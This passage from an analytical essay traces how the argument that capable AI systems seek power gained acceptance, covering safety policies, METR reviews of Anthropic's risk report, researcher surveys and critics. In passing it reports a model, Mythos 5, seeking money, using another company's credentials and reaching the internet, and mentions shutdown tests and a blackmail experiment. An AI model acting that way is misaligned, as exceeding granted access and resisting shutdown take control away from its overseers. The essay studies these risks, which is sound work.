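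| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "instrumental reasoning" | None | Goal Pursuit, if the company can't rule it out |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report | "loss of control" | A long general bibliography | Catastrophe, as a disputed possibility |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "stealth and situational awareness" | None | Goal Pursuit, if the company can't rule it out |
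| May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "loss of control" | Californian law, EU code | A risk to manage |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "sabotage" | None | Catastrophe, as a possibility |
| November 2026 | *Qiushi* essay | goals at odds with human expectations | None | Catastrophe, as a possibility |

The term "drives" had already disappeared by the first document, but the bigger change came later. In 2023, OpenAI made a general claim about most objectives, cited the research behind it, and tested for a fairly modest danger. Several later texts describe a much worse outcome but make no general claim about goals. They omit the middle of the argument, which is the reason to expect that systems with very different goals would all behave dangerously.

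This isn't necessarily a loss of rigour, since "We cannot rule it out" is easier to defend than "optimal for most reward functions" and is enough to justify a precaution. But very unlikely disasters are also possible, so a policy based on possibility gives little guidance about how much precaution to take. That depends on how probable the behaviour is, which Goal Pursuit was supposed to help predict.

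### Low risk, for now

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment had been low in July. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

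The reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. The published review is unflattering, which suggests that Anthropic was not seeking a flattering one.

Their reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement. For a model to cause a catastrophe by sabotage, it has to attempt the sabotage and succeed:

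risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is so weak that only 1 in 10,000 attempts would succeed. If there were a 50% chance that it would try, the risk would be 1 in 20,000. If 1 in 10 attempts by a stronger model would succeed, the same 50% chance would make the risk 1 in 20. Weakness is therefore less reassuring as models improve, and it isn't evidence for or against Goal Pursuit, because a weak model poses little risk whatever it would attempt.

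There were signs that it was already wearing off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after METR had seen far more of the company's private data, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in mid-July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had by then crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automating AI research.

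Better evidence about what models would attempt may come slowly. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has improved a model's behaviour or just taught it to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' safety claims before companies have made any that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

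### Did the vague words help?

"Loss of control" is a boundary object, a term that different groups can share while understanding it differently. A European regulator can take it to mean that nobody can switch a model off. At Anthropic, the related worry is a model that quietly corrupts safety research, and in *Qiushi* the phrase appears alongside complaints about export controls. It would have been much harder to get 28 governments to sign a statement that most sufficiently intelligent agents will seek power.

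It is less clear whether the shared term led them to do anything together. On 20 November 2026, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. The one specific point jacquesthibs reports is that humans should stay involved in military decisions, which both governments could want without any view about machines' goals. Company policies converged on the EU code's categories, which is stronger evidence, but the companies had to comply with regulation and would probably have used whatever words the regulators chose.

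A vague warning is also easy to use for other ends. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, argues that people should take Anthropic's warnings seriously but not use them as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Outsiders can't tell from the phrase "loss of control" alone whether a proposed restriction addresses the danger. They could check if a document explained which systems would seek power and under what conditions.

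## How far has the field accepted the argument, and what explains it?

One series of surveys has presented ordinary machine learning researchers with something close to the whole argument and asked what they think of it. The answers are more direct evidence of their views than conference papers and company policies, which show what a few reviewers and managers were willing to publish.

### Russell's argument in 2016 and 2023

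For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2015. They wrote to 1,634 people in 2016, and 352 (about 21%) replied.

Some respondents read an excerpt from a short piece Russell wrote for the website Edge in 2014. Russell argues that a machine's objective may not match human values, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help with its task. The second point is Goal Pursuit, stated without exceptions. Grace and colleagues asked whether Russell had described an important problem. About 11% answered that the problem wasn't real and 19% that it wasn't important, while 39% chose one of the two highest ratings of importance. But 63% thought that working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only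 about 8% thought it was more valuable.

Grace repeated the questions in 2023 with 2,778 authors from six publication venues. The table compares the earlier answers with the 2023 answers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is important ("very important" in the 2023 report) | 34% | 41% |
| It is among the most important in the field | 5% | 13% |
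| It is harder than other problems in AI | 23% | 36% |
| It is much harder | 10% | 21% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 70% |

Opinion clearly moved in Russell's favour, though respondents in 2023 still didn't generally think the problem was more valuable to work on than other problems. The question can't separate Russell's two points, because someone who worried about badly chosen objectives but had no view on whether machines would seek resources could have given either of the top two answers.

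Another 2023 question isolates the second point better. Grace asked about 650 respondents how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents rated "take actions to attain power" least likely, and it was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. This claim is much weaker than Goal Pursuit because a few systems are enough to make it true, yet the typical respondent still doubted it. Some might answer differently since Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 looking for money and using another company's credentials, but others wouldn't count that as attaining power.

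The best-known results of these surveys, the estimates of extinction risk, are also the hardest to interpret. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. A different group estimated the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, and gave a median of 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Each person answered only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording affected the numbers. The estimates are decent evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the possibility, but they don't reliably show how probable those researchers think it is.

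### Knowing the term and accepting the claim

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about instrumental convergence by name. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and the 111 who responded rated their familiarity with the term on a five-point scale.

According to Field's abstract, 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it. Among academics, 70% had little or no familiarity with it. Markov random fields, a kind of statistical model found in machine learning textbooks, were equally unfamiliar to 41% of all respondents.

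Yet 51% agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". Only about 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, so some people must have accepted a conclusion like Omohundro's without knowing the usual name for the argument. They may not have accepted his reasons. "Spontaneously" suggests an instinct, which his argument doesn't need, so someone could accept the coffee-robot argument and still reject Field's statement. Someone could also agree with the statement because language models imitate people.

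The few safety researchers in the sample, at most ten people, agreed with this statement only slightly more than academics did, averaging 3.7 out of 5 against 3.4. The two groups differed much more on whether people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, with safety researchers averaging 1.3 and academics 2.9. The sample is small, but the main disagreement seems to be about whether people could stop such a machine.

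Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

Field tested this more directly by randomly assigning each participant one of four passages to read. One was by Russell, and another was an ordinary news article that didn't mention existential risk. Readers liked Russell's passage best, but none of the four changed opinions much. With 87 people left by that stage, or about 22 per passage, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a few pages of explanation would persuade most sceptics.

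### Who answers the surveys?

A survey about AI risk may attract people who already worry about it. Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, addresses this concern in the group's *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, the organisers paid respondents, and about 15% of those they contacted took part. Around 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. People who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else.

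This is a good answer to the suspicion that activists produced the result, but it doesn't address the objection from Dietterich, the former AAAI president who had attended the San Juan meeting. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined to take part after reading the questions because many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If people who have barely thought about extinction give the same number as people who have, the number may partly reflect how anyone answers when asked for a probability on a questionnaire.

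Senior researchers also seem to have been less likely to respond. In 2016, respondents averaged about 2,740 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,530 citations and 11.1 years for a sample of non-respondents.

To avoid suggesting an answer, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers an open question in summer 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the replies into categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, while alignment and control got 4.0% and existential risk 3.4%. They conclude in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that public debate has given extreme threats too much prominence.

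Their question measures priorities, though, and a researcher who thinks extinction is a real possibility may still worry more about fraud. The answers also depend on what kind of machine people expect: about 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. O'Donovan and colleagues received 4,260 usable responses to 99,516 invitations, or about 4%, and they assume some self-selection. They asked their question before the shutdown tests, the blackmail experiment and the break-ins of 2026.

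More recent surveys suggest greater concern, but not necessarily about power-seeking. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. In May and June their median was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and 10% if it progressed rapidly. They most often expected a smaller disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace's 2023 survey, which asked a different question, about 35% had chosen slower progress as the pace that would make them most optimistic.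 Researchers could want slower progress because they worry about hacking, unemployment or AI systems that resist being shut down.

### Six thousand papers

Counts of conference papers don't depend on who answers a survey. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Using keywords and a language model, they identified 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics out of 102,329. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. Safety was therefore an established but small subject, with under 3% of all the papers matching only safety keywords.

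They then drew a network of authors with at least two of these papers, linking people who had written together. About 83% of the links joined people in the same camp. After five steps through the network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, against 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random, so the split is real. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, which Roytburg and Miller present as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration arises because a few people in any field have a great many co-authors.

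Co-authorship doesn't show what researchers believe, and a paper on AI safety may have nothing to do with instrumental convergence. But the study helps explain how the argument could become familiar at some conferences and remain unfamiliar to most attendees. Researchers who study discrimination or surveillance seldom write papers with those who study loss of control, and some of the sharpest criticism of existential risk comes from researchers in AI ethics.

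### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet with his students, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One reason was that the best language models contained far more knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. This suggested that their way of learning might be better. Another was that identical copies of a model can learn from different data and pool the results almost at once, while people have to explain things to each other in sentences.

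Hinton also made the instrumental convergence argument in plain language. At an MIT Technology Review conference that week, he warned that a system able to set its own subgoals would soon notice that getting more control helps with almost everything.

Bengio had signed a public letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He wrote on his website that he had cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or even centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He had long known the arguments, having read Russell's book and taken part in the 2019 thread about the coffee robot. He thought he had kept them at a distance partly because it is hard to accept that one's life's work might do great harm. In a May essay on how rogue AIs might arise, he listed self-preservation among the instrumental goals that designers could create unintentionally.

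Neither man cited the power-seeking theorems as his reason. Both already knew, or could easily follow, the argument from goals to subgoals. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed their estimate of when that argument would matter.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, wasn't persuaded. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", and argued that language models were a long way from the intelligence of a cat. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more specific objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They doubted that people would give a system control over anything important before it had performed well on smaller tasks, and thought that a machine which pursued its goals as literally as the paperclip maximiser would fail at those.

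That is a reasonable description of how careful organisations behave. It doesn't cover the case that worried Ngo and colleagues, in which a system understands the tests well enough to pass them. It also assumes that people decide what a system can reach, but Mythos 5 got onto the real internet because a contractor had left a connection open.

Concern about control is now widespread inside the leading companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees, warns of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The statement doesn't explain why an uncontrolled system would be dangerous.

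Others have been more explicit. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) summarises an essay by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, about agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. The hypothetical chess robot Omohundro described in 2008 behaves in much the same way, but steals the resources it needs.

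### Frickel and Gross's four propositions

The proposition that movements start with complaints from high-status people fails here, because Yudkowsky's institute was at work long before Russell took up the cause, and the 1972 meeting on Lake Como led to no movement. Later, Russell's reputation helped get two paragraphs about subgoals into AAAI's magazine, and Bengio's helped give the International AI Safety Report its authority. This is evidence that eminent supporters help a movement succeed once it has started.

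The order of events supports the idea that funding helped the argument gain acceptance. The first large grants came in 2015, the off-switch paper appeared at IJCAI in 2017, and the theorems reached NeurIPS in 2021. But training models with human feedback spread much faster with support from some of the same funders. Funding was probably necessary, since Turner and his colleagues needed an income while they wrote seven versions of one paper, but it doesn't explain why one safety topic did so much better than the other.

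Personal contact explains why people wrote the papers better than it explains why readers accepted the argument. Russell co-wrote one of the formal papers and his centre helped to fund others, while Krakovna had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. But Krueger spent years arguing with Bengio when they were in the same Montreal laboratory, and Bengio changed his mind only after using a chatbot. Personal contact also does not easily explain why some people in Field's survey expected self-preservation drives without knowing the term "instrumental convergence".

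Framing has the best support of the four explanations, but mainly as an account of what researchers would read and publish. Field cites interviews that Vael Gates conducted with around 100 AI experts in 2022, in which machine learning researchers preferred material that was technical, less philosophical and written by people like themselves. The DeepMind researcher who sent colleagues Turner's theorems instead of Omohundro's paper had evidently noticed this preference. No comparison is available to settle the matter, because hardly anyone submitted papers to the main conferences in the original vocabulary of drives and superintelligence. Researchers may also like a text without being persuaded by it, as Field's readers showed with Russell's passage.

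### Did language models do it?

Krueger thinks progress in language models did more to get the argument accepted than any change in the field's culture. This explanation fits Hinton and Bengio almost perfectly, but thousands of less famous researchers less well.

ChatGPT came out between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the fourteen months between the surveys, respondents brought forward their forecasts of human-level AI by 13 to 48 years, depending on the question. Their estimates of the danger did not rise, which suggests that language models had not also convinced them that such machines would be dangerous. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the medians on the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% to 38%. Support for giving safety research more priority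 grew only slightly after 2022, so most of its rise since 2016 came before ChatGPT.

GPT-3 came out in 2020, and it or other language models from before the 2022 survey may have had some influence on the answers. The grants, the workshops, Russell's book or the theorems may have too. Grace didn't run the survey between 2016 and 2022, so the results don't show which of these came just before the change.

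A narrower version of Krueger's claim seems right. Language models removed the objection that the problem was as remote as overpopulation on Mars. That was enough to persuade people who already found the reasoning plausible, as Bengio more or less did by 2019. It gave no reason to accept the argument to those who rejected the inference that a machine would pursue power because power is useful, since a machine arriving in ten years has no more reason to seize power than one arriving in fifty.

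### Who benefits from the warning?

A less flattering explanation is that the argument spread because it suited people with money. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which answered evidence of harm in the 1950s by asking for more research. In this account, AI executives talk about much larger future harms, which makes present harms such as discrimination look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have made.

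Most of the evidence concerns timing. Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, but none of these executives observed the moratorium. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril adds that neither a 2016 US government document nor a 2021 Commission document listed the collapse of society among AI's risks.

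This could explain some of the official attention in 2023, but it is a much weaker explanation of how the argument spread among researchers. Yudkowsky and Omohundro made the argument when there was no such industry to protect. In 2019 the argument's most prominent opponent was the chief AI scientist of Facebook, a company with as much to lose from regulation as any. Kayser-Bril also thinks the warnings rely more on *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* than on facts, which is truer of some newspaper coverage than of Bostrom's paper.

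The charge that companies warned of catastrophe to fend off regulation also implies that they would stop once regulation was no longer a threat. But in September 2026, when the Trump administration was largely resisting binding rules, Axios reported that the laboratories were asking someone to slow them down. Kayser-Bril could answer that a slowdown run by the government would protect whoever was already ahead, and some executives may want one for that reason.

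Employees have less to gain from exaggerating the danger. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic the month it was published, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon wrote that the fear "is not a marketing stunt", and that many executives tone it down in public to sound sensible. Coxon had just left a well-paid job, which makes this account of what colleagues believe fairly credible, but it doesn't show that their beliefs are correct.

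In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres direct a similar charge at a movement instead of an industry. They argue that the race to build general AI and the warnings about it come from one family of ideologies, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority). They trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and point out that very rich people finance them. The early history partly supports their account, since the argument took shape on the Extropians list and Musk funded both safety grants and the founding of OpenAI.

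Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, makes much the same case against the study of existential risk and also attacks Bostrom's reasoning. Grba sees no reason to think that software with a fixed goal would conceive of domination and make it its "ultimate purpose". But Bostrom describes power as a means, and the paperclip machine's final goal is always to make paperclips. Grba's objection that Russell writes as if human interests were all alike is stronger. Disempowering humanity is a less precise idea than it sounds, because some people already have very little power and others might use a machine to take what is left.

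An argument's origins don't show whether it is sound, but they may explain why it received money that other research didn't. Critics on the ethics side add that the argument draws attention away from people whom AI systems are already harming. There is little sign of this at the main conferences, where Roytburg and Miller counted slightly more ethics papers than safety papers. The complaint is more plausible for donations and ministers' attention, which their count doesn't cover.

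Gebru and Torres would prefer developers to build systems that have well-defined tasks and that people can test properly. Someone who accepts instrumental convergence could agree, as long as such a system could act only within its task.

### Drexler's assemblers

Scientists don't always accept futurist ideas about their fields. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by positioning reactive molecules precisely. He warned that escaped copies might consume all life on Earth, a scenario known as "grey goo". The idea was popular with many of the people who later discussed superintelligence, and Drexler went on to praise Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*.

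Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible because the mechanical fingers needed to control every atom in a reaction would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes build complicated molecules without fingers. In December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of letters between the two, in which Smalley accused Drexler and those around him of frightening children.

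Sarah Kaplan, a professor of strategic management, and Joanna Radin, a historian of science, studied this exchange in 2011 as a case of boundary work. They argue that the magazine's editors helped reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing positions, in a debate that influenced policy and research. The same week as the exchange, President George W. Bush signed a law giving nanotechnology billions of dollars. An earlier version had called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's subject, but the final version called for one on "molecular self-assembly", which chemists were already working on.

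| | Assemblers | Instrumental convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Leading figures in the field | A Nobel-winning chemist led the opposition | Russell supported it from 2013, Hinton and Bengio from 2023 |
| Money | Governments mostly funded other kinds of nanotechnology | Donors paid for research on the danger itself |
| Technical work | Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) | Formal models from 2016 to 2022 |
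| Milder framing | 2004, after the law had passed | 2015 and 2016, before most of the technical papers |
| Something to test | No general-purpose assembler | Language models, from about 2022 |

The comparison with Drexler's work counts against the idea that mathematics was decisive. *Nanosystems*, a long book of physical calculations based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, is more detailed than any of the power-seeking papers, yet it didn't persuade most chemists. Changing the framing didn't work by itself either. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need self-replicating machines, which removed the most frightening part of the story, but by then chemists had the funding and had claimed the word "nanotechnology".

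Chemists and materials scientists had very different incentives from AI researchers. They depended on public money that a scare about grey goo could have endangered, so they had good reason to distance themselves from Drexler. AI researchers had a similar worry when Musk and Hawking began to warn about their field. But from 2015 Musk and Open Philanthropy also offered them grants to work on safety, and a researcher could accept one without endorsing Bostrom.

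The objections also differed. Smalley gave physical reasons why an assembler could never work, whereas most of the AI critics thought superintelligence was far away or that sensible designers would take precautions. Progress in AI could weaken the claim that superintelligence was far away, even without new arguments.

With only two cases and so many differences between them, nobody can say which difference decided the outcome. The dates do rule out the simplest explanation, that AI had working examples and nanotechnology didn't. The off-switch paper and the first power-seeking theorems both came out when language models were still poor evidence for Omohundro's predictions. By then, a co-author of the standard AI textbook supported his argument and donors were willing to pay people to work on it, while Drexler had neither kind of support in chemistry.
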